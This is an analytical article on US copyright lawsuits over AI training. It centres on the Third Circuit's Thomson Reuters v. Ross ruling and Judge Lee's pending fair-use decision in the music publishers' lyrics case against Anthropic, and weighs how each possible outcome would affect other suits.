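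Ross cited much the same precedents as Anthropic's supporters, including the Google Books case, *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle*. As Brinsa explains, the court distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The court read the software cases as permitting copying that was necessary to reach functional elements, which copyright doesn't protect, and to make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used headnotes because that was faster.

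A fourth precedent was the Third Circuit's own April 2026 decision in *American Society for Testing v. UpCodes*. The court held that a website probably made fair use of technical standards that building codes incorporate, even though it copied them word for word. The site published the standards to tell people what the law is. Sterne Kessler pointed out that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site harmed its market, and that Thomson Reuters seemed to have better evidence of harm.

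The second factor slightly favored Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

On the third factor, the amount used, the appeals court was harsher than Bibas, who had decided it in Ross's favor, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross stressed that it had used only a small share of Westlaw. The appeals judges replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross took more than it needed because it had the free opinions and no transformative purpose. Alsup and Chhabria had both decided this factor in the developer's favor after finding the training transformative. In all three cases, whether the court found the amount excessive depended largely on its view of the purpose, and the same will probably be true for Lee.

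Brinsa reports that the court found market harm under the fourth fair use factor because Ross meant customers to buy its product in place of Westlaw. Ross had also argued that its tool would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would stall AI development, but its defense still failed.

### Market harm without infringing output

The court's finding on the fourth factor could matter a good deal to AI developers. Ross's search results didn't infringe, because they were public court opinions, but the court still counted their competition with Westlaw as market harm. Alsup and several law professors had said that competition from a model's outputs doesn't count unless the outputs infringe. That rule is hard to reconcile with *Ross*, and the music publishers can now cite an appeals court ruling against it.

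This is still quite different from market dilution. Ross sold one product that customers could buy instead of Westlaw, and some did. Nobody had to estimate how thousands of new works by other people would affect the income from an old one. The publishers would need Lee to extend the reasoning from a product that replaces the owner's to a general-purpose tool that helps other people write competing songs.

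The case is less useful to them on lost fees for training. Bibas had found harm to both the existing market for legal research and a potential market for data to train legal AI. Commentators disagree about how far the appeals court endorsed his finding on the potential market. The court didn't have to rely on it, because direct substitution was enough to decide the market-harm factor. Lee could therefore agree with the result in *Ross* and still follow Alsup and Chhabria in disregarding lost training fees.

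Thomson Reuters' refusal to license Ross also makes the case an awkward precedent for the publishers' argument. A copyright owner may be able to claim a market it has not entered, but Ross could not have paid a fee that Thomson Reuters was unwilling to accept. The music publishers have sold training licenses, and those deals would support their argument better than *Ross* does.

### How Ross differs from Claude

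The court described Ross's system as "not a generative AI" because it created no new expression, and did not rule on systems that do. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers still expected other litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. In *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* (2026), World IP Review also expected plaintiffs and judges to reuse the court's approach to fair use.

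The facts of the two cases compare as follows:

| | Ross and headnotes | Claude and lyrics | Difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product does | Finds passages in court opinions | Writes text and code of almost any kind | Anthropic |
| Competition with the owner | Ross marketed a replacement for Westlaw | Supplying lyrics is one use among many | Anthropic |
| Copied text shown to users | Never | Yes, in the publishers' tests | Publishers |
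| Type of work | Largely factual | Creative | Publishers |
| Free alternative | Ten million court opinions | Other text, including songs out of copyright | Unclear |
| Licensing | Owner refused | Owners have licensed music AI companies | Publishers, slightly |

The first two rows matter most for the training claim. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit looked beyond the training to the finished product, which gives the publishers appellate support for asking Lee to do the same.

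Looking at the end product can also lead to a victory for the developer. Chhabria did so when he judged Meta's downloading, and he found that people use Llama for very different things from reading novels. Ross could not make that argument because its engine did only legal research. If the engine had also translated letters, written computer code and planned holidays, the court would have had to decide whether to judge the training by legal research alone or by everything the product did. Lee has to make that choice about Claude without a rule from *Ross*.

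The sentence about ease and necessity helps the publishers somewhat more. They had argued that Anthropic didn't need their particular songs, but that is true of almost any owner's work. The Third Circuit more reasonably asked whether Ross needed to copy headnotes at all when it could have worked from the opinions. The equivalent question here is whether Anthropic could have built much the same Claude without copyrighted lyrics.

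The answer is less clear for Anthropic than it was for Ross. A writer could draw the same questions from court opinions as from the headnotes, because both contain the same law. Old songs that are out of copyright would teach a model about verse and rhyme, but not much about how people write songs now. Separating copyrighted lyrics from the rest of the web would have taken work, but after *Ross*, relying on that inconvenience would be risky for Anthropic.

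The publishers have better facts on the output claim than Thomson Reuters had. Ross lost even though it never displayed a headnote, and Claude has displayed whole lyrics. A user who asks for the words of a song wants the same thing from Claude as from a licensed lyrics site, so the appeals court's comparison of ultimate purposes would count heavily against fair use for those outputs. That comparison would not settle whether Anthropic or the user makes the copy. The judges had no reason to discuss a similar question, because Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying.

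*Ross* also involved bad conduct that Lee doesn't have before her. Brinsa reports that the judges, in a footnote, described an employee who posed as a solo practitioner and attempts to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials. They thought this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. The closest equivalent for Anthropic would be the pirate libraries, which Lee kept out of the first publishers' suit.

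### The argument over how far it reaches

Two advocacy groups reacted to the decision in opposite ways. Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. On the group's blog, Madigan (2026) presented the decision as bad news for companies such as Anthropic in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favors broad fair use, criticized the judges in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for serious mistakes, such as getting the merger doctrine wrong, and for doing "a disservice to fair use".

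The Copyright Alliance's view fits the court's method better than the court's holding. Developers can no longer assume that training is transformative just because users never see the copied works, and they may face claims of market harm even if their outputs infringe nothing. But the court tied its holding to direct competition and a highly similar purpose. Companies have the most reason to worry if their products do the same job as the works they copied. A company that trains a music generator on recordings is more like Ross than Anthropic is.

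The merger doctrine denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. It is a natural objection to copyright in headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and generally to follow the court's language. The editors' choice of which points to summarize doesn't fully answer the objection, since merger concerns how many ways a chosen point can be worded. But all 2,243 headnotes differed substantially from the opinions they summarized, so each point could be worded in at least two ways. Whichever side is right, the dispute has little to do with lyrics, because a songwriter can express an idea in many ways.

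The complaint about fair use is more relevant to Anthropic. Law firms that switched to Ross presumably wanted a better or cheaper way to search, and copyright in the headnotes gives Westlaw no monopoly on legal search. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had called the trial ruling "puzzling" because it found no transformative use even though it accepted that the search engine's output did not replicate headnotes. The appeals court in effect replied that Ross used its rival's work as a shortcut to build a competing product. That answer is reasonable for Ross, but it would be much less reasonable for a developer whose product only occasionally competes with the copied work, and the court did not apply it to such a developer.

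### The ruling's effect in California and Ross's next steps

Lee can consider the Third Circuit's opinion but doesn't have to follow it, because that court's decisions bind trial judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Since the opinion comes from an appeals court, she will probably want to explain why she accepts or rejects its reasoning. If she rules for Anthropic on training, the easiest explanation would be that Claude is a general-purpose generative model, while Ross sold a direct replacement for Westlaw. She could then avoid deciding whether the Third Circuit's reasoning is right.

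The decision may not be final. In early October, Ross reportedly said it intended to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026). It planned to ask the Third Circuit first for rehearing en banc, meaning by the full court instead of a panel of three. Thomson Reuters did not oppose Ross's request for more time (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*, 2026), and the clerk gave Ross until November 3 (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026).

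Ross then petitioned the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. No decision had emerged by early December. Appeals courts rarely grant such petitions, but if the full court did, it would normally vacate the panel's opinion, and the publishers would lose their only appellate precedent on AI training. If the court refuses, Ross will have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court.

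## October 2026: the hearings and why reports said other lawsuits were at stake

Lee heard the fair-use motions in an all-day hearing on October 21, 2026, about three months after the hearing date listed in the publishers' March motion. She held another hearing on October 30. On both days she pressed the lawyers about what Claude writes, though the claim that matters most to other AI developers is about training.

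### How Claude's lyrics threaten demand for songs

According to EconoTimes, the publishers' attorney, Matt Oppenheim, told Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests in six months for synthetic lyrics, meaning new lyrics that Claude writes. He warned that songs made with AI could displace other music. Lee asked what Claude's lyric writing had to do with demand for the publishers' own songs.

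The number is not an answer to her question. A request costs the publishers money only if someone turns the lyrics into a song, releases it and finds listeners who then play the publishers' songs less. Many people who ask Claude for lyrics presumably want a birthday verse or a joke about a colleague, and would never have paid for a song.

If 120,000 is a complete count, it comes to about 650 requests a day. Even if users had released a song from every request, the six-month total would be less than three days' worth of the AI-generated tracks that Deezer was receiving in November 2025. The publishers can instead rely on the rule about widespread conduct, but then the count of requests to Claude adds little to their case on market harm. The count is better evidence about purpose, because it shows that people use Claude to write lyrics.

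Anthropic's attorney, Sonal Mehta, said that training is transformative and leads to new content, and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model. Her argument had to cover other models because of the same rule about widespread copying. This argument may not be enough by itself, since Anthropic has to prove fair use, but the company also has its expert's analysis of demand for online lyrics.

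Lee's question is a small sign that she is taking dilution seriously. A judge who agreed with Alsup that lawful competition never counts wouldn't need to know how Claude's new lyrics affect demand. But a careful judge might ask anyway, to have a second ground for her decision if an appeals court rejects the first.

### Mash-ups and how to divide the case

Lee "appeared open" that day to Anthropic's argument that training Claude on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360. She also said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

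The mash-up remark could affect the dispute over training as well as the one over outputs. The publishers argue that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics. If some of those outputs are lawful, they are poor evidence of an unlawful purpose, and Lee has less reason to count them as market harm. The publishers would then have to rely more on the verbatim copies, which Anthropic blames on whoever typed the prompt.

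Lee could divide the case in several ways, and her choice would affect the result. She could decide training separately from outputs, separate full lyrics from altered ones, or treat prompts typed by the publishers' investigators differently from those typed by ordinary users. Anthropic does best if she considers training by itself, because the copying then looks like one small part of building a general-purpose model, while the publishers would benefit most if she considered training together with the verbatim lyrics.

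### The hearing on October 30

Nine days later, Lee sounded less receptive to Anthropic. Law360 reported that she called its fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of AI output in dispute.

A plausible reason for the first complaint is that Anthropic relies on Claude's outputs in one argument and sets them aside in another. It argues that training is transformative because Claude produces new content. But when the publishers point to copied lyrics, the company says that outputs are a separate matter and that users cause them. A court can reconcile these positions if it judges the purpose of training by what the model mostly does and treats the occasional copied lyric as a separate act, but that requires Anthropic to say which outputs belong to which argument.

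The publishers have contributed to the confusion by grouping very different kinds of altered lyrics as "mashups and mangled copies". They also count new lyrics that copy nothing as market harm from training. Without agreed categories, Lee can't easily say which outputs infringe, which are fair use and which are only competition.

Judge Lee had not ruled on the fair-use motions over the 499 songs by early December. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed the claims in the publishers' second suit on November 4, with permission to amend them, but that order did not decide the fair-use motions.

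### What a judge's questions can reveal

Judges use hearings to test arguments, and some are hardest on the side they expect to rule for, because they want to know whether its position will survive an appeal. So "appeared open" and "slippery" can both be accurate. Lee may think that Anthropic should win on training but that its lawyers explained the outputs badly.

Earlier AI hearings in her district are a mixed guide to how judges will rule. In May 2025, Alsup told the lawyers in *Bartz* that he was leaning toward finding that Anthropic's copying of pirated books was unlawful but its later uses were fair. He warned them that "sometimes I say that and change my mind", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). But his ruling a month later followed that outline, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books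 to Train AI Models* (2025) reported.

Chhabria's questions in *Kadrey* predicted his reasoning but not the winner. He kept asking about dilution, which seemed to favor the authors and became the main theme of his opinion, but he ruled for Meta.

Lee's own record is probably the most useful guide to how her comments at a hearing relate to her rulings. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reports that at the November 2024 hearing on the injunction, she asked whether the order would cover hundreds of thousands or even millions of songs, and whether it would extend to versions of Claude that other companies build into their products. The blogger, who attended, also recalled her describing fair use in AI training as a novel, cutting-edge question, while both sides treated it as fairly settled. Four months later, her order took up both concerns. She refused the injunction partly because of its scope,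 and wrote that the fair-use question was open.

If Judge Lee works the same way now, her ruling will probably sort Claude's outputs into categories and treat them differently. She raised that problem at both hearings, which gives this prediction some support. The hearings are much weaker evidence about who will win on training. "Appeared open" is a reporter's impression of Lee, and she criticized the same party nine days later. Alsup, by contrast, stated a conclusion and said how firmly he held it.

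They are also little help in predicting when Lee will rule. In July 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Which judge will decide fair use next in AI copyright litigation* (2025) predicted that Lee would be next, possibly by the end of that year. Her hearing was then set for November 12, 2025. Alsup ruled about a month after his hearing, and Chhabria about eight weeks after his. Lee took four months to rule on the injunction, and the same delay after October 30 would mean a ruling around the end of February 2027.

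### Where the "dozens of lawsuits" came from

News reports had said since the spring that the motions mattered beyond this case. In April, Reuters' *Anthropic seeks pivotal court win in music publisher lawsuit over AI training* (2026) said Anthropic's filing addressed "the key question for a wave of high-stakes copyright cases" and called the suit one of dozens.

On the day of the first October hearing, The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) predicted that Lee's ruling "will likely influence dozens of lawsuits", including ones brought by writers, artists and news organizations. The next day, EconoTimes wrote that the fair-use question "could shape dozens of AI copyright cases".

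The fair-use question will almost certainly shape dozens of cases, because defendants raise it in most of them. The prediction that Lee's answer will influence the other judges is less certain. Neither October article quotes a lawyer or scholar who makes that prediction, and EconoTimes relied on Reuters for its account of the hearing, so the reports are not independent expert opinions. The News International gives one reason for its view, which is that two federal judges in California had already considered the issue and not fully agreed.

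"Dozens" is a fair count of the other lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025) gives the total as of October 2025. By June 2026, AI companies had faced more than 100 suits of all kinds, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Harfield (2026) reported another eight AI copyright suits filed in November 2026 in the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*. Whether Lee's ruling will matter to these suits depends on what it adds to earlier decisions.

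### A third opinion in a divided district

Lee would be the third judge in the Northern District of California to rule on training a language model, after Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution and about pirated copies. If she sided with one of them, that would not bind other judges, but a judge choosing between the two views would have a newer opinion to read, by someone who had studied both.

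How much Lee's ruling adds depends on the issue. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), a law firm's forecast from February, described an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, and sharp disagreement on other questions. Other judges will learn little if Lee joins that consensus, but if she rejects it, plaintiffs will have their first ruling from an American judge that training a general-purpose generative model on copyrighted text serves much the same purpose as the text. *Ross* doesn't count as one because Ross sold a legal search engine.

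Support from Lee would make Chhabria's dilution theory look less like one judge's idea, while rejection would leave it isolated in the district where he developed its most detailed form. Of the two earlier judges, only Chhabria is still hearing cases, since Alsup has retired.

The effect of Lee's opinion is easiest to predict in her own other cases. As of October 2025, she was also presiding over the combined copyright suits about Google's generative AI. She wouldn't have to follow her earlier decision in those suits, but she would need a reason to depart from it, and lawyers on both sides will read the lyrics ruling for signs of how she might rule.

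### Evidence that the book authors lacked

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross*, the publishers can point to a product that displayed the copied text. This is the best reason to expect Lee's ruling to influence other cases, at least those where plaintiffs say a model reproduces their work. She may have to decide whether such outputs count against the training as well, a question that Alsup and Chhabria could avoid.

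The evidence about lyrics may be less useful in other lawsuits. A popular lyric is short and appears on many websites, so it recurs in training data and a model memorizes it more easily than an ordinary news article or a chapter of an obscure novel. A newspaper or novelist would need to show that a model reproduces their own text, but they could use Lee's legal reasoning about how outputs affect a training claim.

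The publishers have also argued market dilution much more fully than the *Kadrey* authors did. Fenwick described Chhabria's opinion as a roadmap for later plaintiffs, and the publishers followed it, using the royalty pool as their example. A ruling would show whether that argument works.

It could be one of the better tests available, because the authors suing OpenAI in New York have had trouble getting their evidence admitted. On October 6, Judge Sidney Stein struck a supplemental report by their expert, Michael Lasinski, and barred the authors from relying on a study of market dilution, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). His one-paragraph order didn't decide whether dilution counts as harm.

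The publishers' argument is fuller, but their evidence may not be strong, because much of it concerns AI music in general. For other lawsuits, Lee's reasoning therefore matters more than who wins. If she holds that lawful competition never counts under the fourth factor, every developer could cite her ruling against other plaintiffs, including novelists and photographers. If she holds only that these publishers failed to connect Claude to any loss, the next plaintiffs can hire a better expert, which is roughly what happened after *Kadrey*.

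### No Ninth Circuit ruling on fair use

Trial judges' opinions carry more weight when no appeals court above them has ruled on the same question. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, noted in slides from July that *Bartz* had settled and *Kadrey* had produced no early appeal on fair use. On September 16, the Ninth Circuit decided a generative AI case, *Doe v. GitHub*. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), the court upheld the dismissal of claims that a coding model had removed copyright information. The decision therefore gives trial judges no rule about whether training is fair use.

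Without a Ninth Circuit ruling, judges in California are more likely to read Lee's ruling closely, but that doesn't give them a reason to agree with her. They also have more appellate guidance than they did in 2025. The Third Circuit's opinion in *Ross* doesn't bind them, but many will give an appeals court's reasoning more attention than another district judge's. Any influence Lee's ruling has because the Ninth Circuit hasn't ruled will end when it does.

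### The case for less influence

A larger case may soon overshadow this one. In April 2025, a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, went to Stein's court in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) calls the case perhaps the most closely watched AI lawsuit in the world.

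| | Lyrics case | OpenAI litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Lee, San Jose | Stein, Manhattan |
| Main works | Song lyrics | Books and news articles |
| Number of works | 499 | 10.8 million asserted by publishers |
| Friend-of-the-court briefs | 6 | 56 |
| Appeals court above | Ninth Circuit | Second Circuit |

The US government and others support fair use in the New York case, and several briefs there also attack market dilution, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). None of the six briefs before Lee came from the government. For an author or a newspaper, the facts of Stein's case will usually be closer than those of Lee's. Lee's ruling could still matter in New York if it comes first, since both sides would immediately send it to Stein, but he has enough briefs to reach his own view without it.

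The lyrics case also has an unusual set of facts. Lee excluded the piracy claim, the publishers dropped secondary liability, and some of the tested outputs came from early Claude models with weaker guardrails. Anthropic says it picked up the lyrics incidentally while collecting public web text. A developer that bought photographs to train an image generator couldn't say that, and a photographer who sued it could argue that a ruling for Anthropic doesn't apply to her case. The royalty-pool argument fits music better than books, since novelists mostly earn from each copy sold.

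The prediction about "dozens of lawsuits" is therefore most convincing if Lee answers a legal question that all of them share, such as whether lawful competition counts as market harm or whether a judge should assess training together with outputs. It is much less convincing if her ruling is about what happened to demand for 499 songs. Her October questions covered both, and she could write either kind of opinion.

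## What a ruling for either side would mean for training claims in other lawsuits

By August 29, 2026, plaintiffs had filed 138 AI copyright suits in US courts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The map marks fewer than ten as wholly settled or dismissed, so about 130 were pending. The blog's March map, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), had listed 97, so plaintiffs were filing about eight suits a month. Guo (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026*, reported new filings that month, and Harfield counted eight in November. At that pace, the total would have reached about 160 by early December.

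The blog's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) counts every suit filed, even if a court later combines it with others, so the number of separate disputes is smaller. The list also includes some cases that aren't about training, such as Google's suit against the scraping company SerpApi, but most of the rest contain a training claim. Lee's ruling should matter most in her own cases and in other suits against Anthropic, and least in suits against other companies outside the Ninth Circuit.

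| Group | Suit | Judge | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Lee | Second publishers' suit v. Anthropic | Lee | Some claims dismissed November 4; publishers may amend |
| | BMG v. Anthropic | Lee | Hearing on partial dismissal February 24, 2027 |
| | Google generative AI litigation | Lee | No fair-use ruling |
| Other suits against Anthropic | Sony and Warner | None assigned by August 29 | Early; filed in summer 2026 |
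| | Round Hill | Breyer | Early; filed in 2026 |
| | Carreyrou and other authors | Pitts | Early; now separate from suits against other companies |
| Same district | Authors and Entrepreneur Media v. Meta | Chhabria | Hearing February 25, 2027; Entrepreneur trial May 3 |
| | Authors v. Nvidia | Tigar | No fair-use ruling |
| Elsewhere | OpenAI litigation, New York | Stein | Fair-use motions pending |
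| | Record labels v. Suno, Massachusetts | Saylor | Warner settled; Universal and Sony continue |
| | Record labels v. Udio, New York | Hellerstein | Universal and Warner settled; Sony continues |

### Lee's other cases

BMG's suit is the most similar to the one Lee is about to decide. It also concerns Anthropic's Claude models, and it covers 493 compositions, almost as many as the first publishers' suit. Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss BMG's claims about newer models' outputs and about removed copyright information but, PayAuthors notes, not the training claim. Lee will probably apply her ruling to that claim before any other judge has to consider the ruling.

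The Google litigation combines suits by writers and visual artists. A schedule that ChatGPT Is Eating the World published in 2025 listed May 6, 2026 as the last day to argue summary judgment, and the court had not ruled on fair use by then. Lee's reasoning about Claude would apply easily to a Google model that writes text. It would apply less well to an image generator, because its output is the same kind of work as the artists' own.

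The August map also lists Lee as the judge in Strike 3 Holdings' suit against Meta over adult films and in a suit against Nvidia.

### The second publishers' suit

The publishers filed this case on January 28, 2026, after Lee refused to let them add a piracy claim to their first case. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported that they also sued two of Anthropic's founders personally, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. The publishers allege that Anthropic used BitTorrent to download lyrics, sheet music and songbooks from pirate libraries, and that it trained Claude on their works.

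The suit covers 20,517 works and seeks more than $3 billion, roughly the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work. Even without the training claim, the publishers could seek the same amount for the torrenting.

The complaint has become narrower since January. The publishers dropped their vicarious claim with Lee's approval but can bring it back, according to the music-business site AI Musicpreneur. On August 3, Anthropic and Amodei filed separate motions to dismiss parts of what remained, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

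Anthropic challenged the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright information, but not the training or torrenting claims. It said the publishers had given no example of Claude reproducing any of the works in this suit, and it asked Lee to dismiss the output claim permanently. It also said the law on copyright information applies only when that information is removed from a complete work, here a full musical composition, and that the publishers never alleged Anthropic had one.

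Amodei asked Lee to dismiss the claim that he had directly infringed by torrenting. His lawyers wrote that the complaint "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", although it has almost 200 paragraphs on copying by other people. The publishers replied on August 31 that a chief executive infringes directly when he authorizes or directs the copying, and they allege that Amodei told employees to torrent from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). His motion didn't cover a separate claim that he contributed to other people's infringement.

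On November 4, a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed them to amend, Law360 reported. The judge was almost certainly Lee, who was due to hear both motions that day. Law360 broadly described the result as a dismissal of claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. But the motions challenged only some claims, and judges rarely dismiss claims that nobody has challenged, so the training and torrenting claims against Anthropic probably survived.

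Lee probably accepted the arguments in the motions that the publishers gave no example of a copied output, identified no complete composition from which Anthropic had removed information, and did not allege that Amodei copied anything himself. Her permission to amend suggests she thought the publishers might be able to supply the missing facts. They had not publicly filed a new complaint by early December.

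### How far a loss could follow Anthropic

Several other music companies have filed similar claims. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) describes a suit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell over "thousands if not tens of thousands" of songs, including "Hallelujah" and "I Am the Walrus". The publishers allege that Anthropic torrented from the same two pirate libraries and scraped the licensed lyrics services Musixmatch and LyricFind. Anthropic responded that the publishers' lawyers were "recycling allegations" from earlier cases. There were five music cases against Anthropic by September, including one by Round Hill Music, and Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reports another in October.

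Lee's decision will bind only the parties to her case, but Anthropic is one of them. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let judges stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it had fully argued and lost, even when the new plaintiff took no part in the first case. So if Lee rejected fair use and her ruling became part of a final judgment, BMG, Sony, Warner and Round Hill could ask their judges to hold Anthropic to it. If Anthropic won, it could use the ruling to help persuade those judges, but the ruling would not bind the four companies, because they have not had a chance to argue the issue in court.

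The other music companies would have this advantage only when the issue is the same, and market harm may differ between catalogs. The Supreme Court also advised caution when an earlier judgment favored the defendant. Anthropic would surely cite its win on training in *Bartz*, though that case ended in a settlement.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO are parties to both of the publishers' suits, so a final judgment in the first, which covers 499 songs, could stop either side from arguing the same issue again in the second, which covers 20,517. These publishers therefore have much more at stake in Lee's decision than the $75 million maximum in the first suit.

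Authors suing Anthropic have less in common with the publishers. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge made the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI separately. As a result, more judges have reason to read Lee's opinion and could disagree with it.

Some authors' claims may fail before a court considers fair use. Anthropic argues that writers who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement missed the three-year deadline for copyright claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

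### Suits against other companies

No other developer is a party to the publishers' case, so a loss for Anthropic wouldn't prevent Google or OpenAI from arguing fair use in their own cases. They and their opponents could cite Lee's opinion only as persuasive authority.

A judge in Lee's district who agrees with her can reuse her reasoning with little adjustment, because the same Ninth Circuit precedents apply. Judge Charles Breyer, for example, could do so in Round Hill's case against Anthropic and in the training suits against Databricks and Salesforce. The same precedents also bind the court in Los Angeles, where Disney is suing the image generator Midjourney.

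Stein's court in New York is in the Second Circuit. The litigation there keeps growing, and Copyhype (2026) reported in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Suno case is in Massachusetts, which is under another appeals court, the First Circuit.

A win or loss for Anthropic won't tell those judges much by itself. Lee could reach the same result for reasons that help entirely different plaintiffs, as the main possibilities show:

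| Lee's decision on training | Plaintiffs it helps | Plaintiffs it hurts or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use; lawful competition never counts | None on market harm | Novelists, musicians and artists who rely on dilution |
| Fair use; the evidence of harm was too thin | Those with better evidence | The same publishers in their second suit |
| Not fair use, because Claude reproduces lyrics | Those whose works models reproduce | Most novelists |
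| Not fair use, because of dilution | Musicians, genre novelists, illustrators | Authors whom readers seek out by name |
| Not fair use, because of lost licenses | Music companies, news and journal publishers | Programmers who give their code away |

### If training is fair use and dilution never counts

In this outcome, Lee would agree with Alsup that lawful competition isn't market harm, however much of it there is. Plaintiffs who rely on dilution would have a weaker case in every court that followed her, and hiring better experts wouldn't help. Many novelists would then have little evidence of harm, since models seldom reproduce their books and both earlier judges refused to count lost training fees.

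Companies that make music and image generators would probably gain the most from such a rule. OpenAI and Google can already argue that a general-purpose model serves a different purpose from a novel. Suno can't make that argument as easily, because people use both its product and the labels' recordings to get music. Competition from new songs is the obvious harm for the labels to claim, and this rule would eliminate that claim.

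But Lee could rule for Anthropic in a way that doesn't protect Suno. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the appeals court counted competition from search results that didn't infringe. To be consistent with that decision, she could hold that competition counts when the developer's own product replaces the copied work, but not when users write new works with a general tool. That rule would protect Claude but might not protect Suno, which delivers finished songs. The labels could then cite the opinion against Suno, even though Anthropic had won.

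The New York court may reach a similar result without relying on Lee's ruling. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* predicts that Stein will take guidance from *Romanova v. Amilus*, a recent Second Circuit opinion by Judge Pierre Leval, who also wrote the Google Books decision. Leval emphasized the classic market harm, in which a copier offers the public the original's protected expression as a substitute. AI songs that copy nothing don't cause this harm, so the opinion gives OpenAI a better argument against dilution in that court than any ruling by Lee could.

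### If the evidence of harm is too thin

Lee could instead accept that dilution might count as market harm but find that Anthropic had better evidence. That would resemble *Kadrey*, and in principle every other plaintiff could still argue dilution with their own evidence.

The plaintiffs best placed to do so are Sony, Warner, BMG and Round Hill. They aren't bound by the publishers' failure, and they didn't make Universal's statements to investors about royalty dilution. They can also collect newer evidence. In October 2025, Lee set a November 12 deadline for fact-gathering in the first publishers' suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The later plaintiffs therefore have at least another year of AI songs and licensing deals to study.

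Universal, Concord and ABKCO would be worse off. Losing an issue for lack of proof still counts as a loss, so Anthropic could argue in the second suit that the publishers already had their chance to prove it. The publishers would answer that the songs are different and the market has changed. Lee would have to decide how much of her first ruling depended on the 499 songs in that case.

A second failure would also hurt plaintiffs more than the first did. One could blame the first on the *Kadrey* authors' lawyers, who barely argued dilution. The music publishers had Chhabria's opinion to work from, plenty of money, and an industry that keeps detailed records of who earns what. If they couldn't prove the harm, other judges might reasonably suspect that it is small, or that nobody can trace it to training. The question would formally stay open, but judges would be more skeptical of an expert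 testifying for a novelist.

Some plaintiffs may not get a chance to improve their evidence. Stein has already barred the authors suing OpenAI from relying on a study of dilution, so a ruling that called for better studies would do little to help them.

### If Claude's copying of lyrics makes the training unfair

Lee might hold that training a model on lyrics isn't fair use when the model then outputs them. A loss for Anthropic on this ground would be the easiest to reconcile with the book rulings, because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output.

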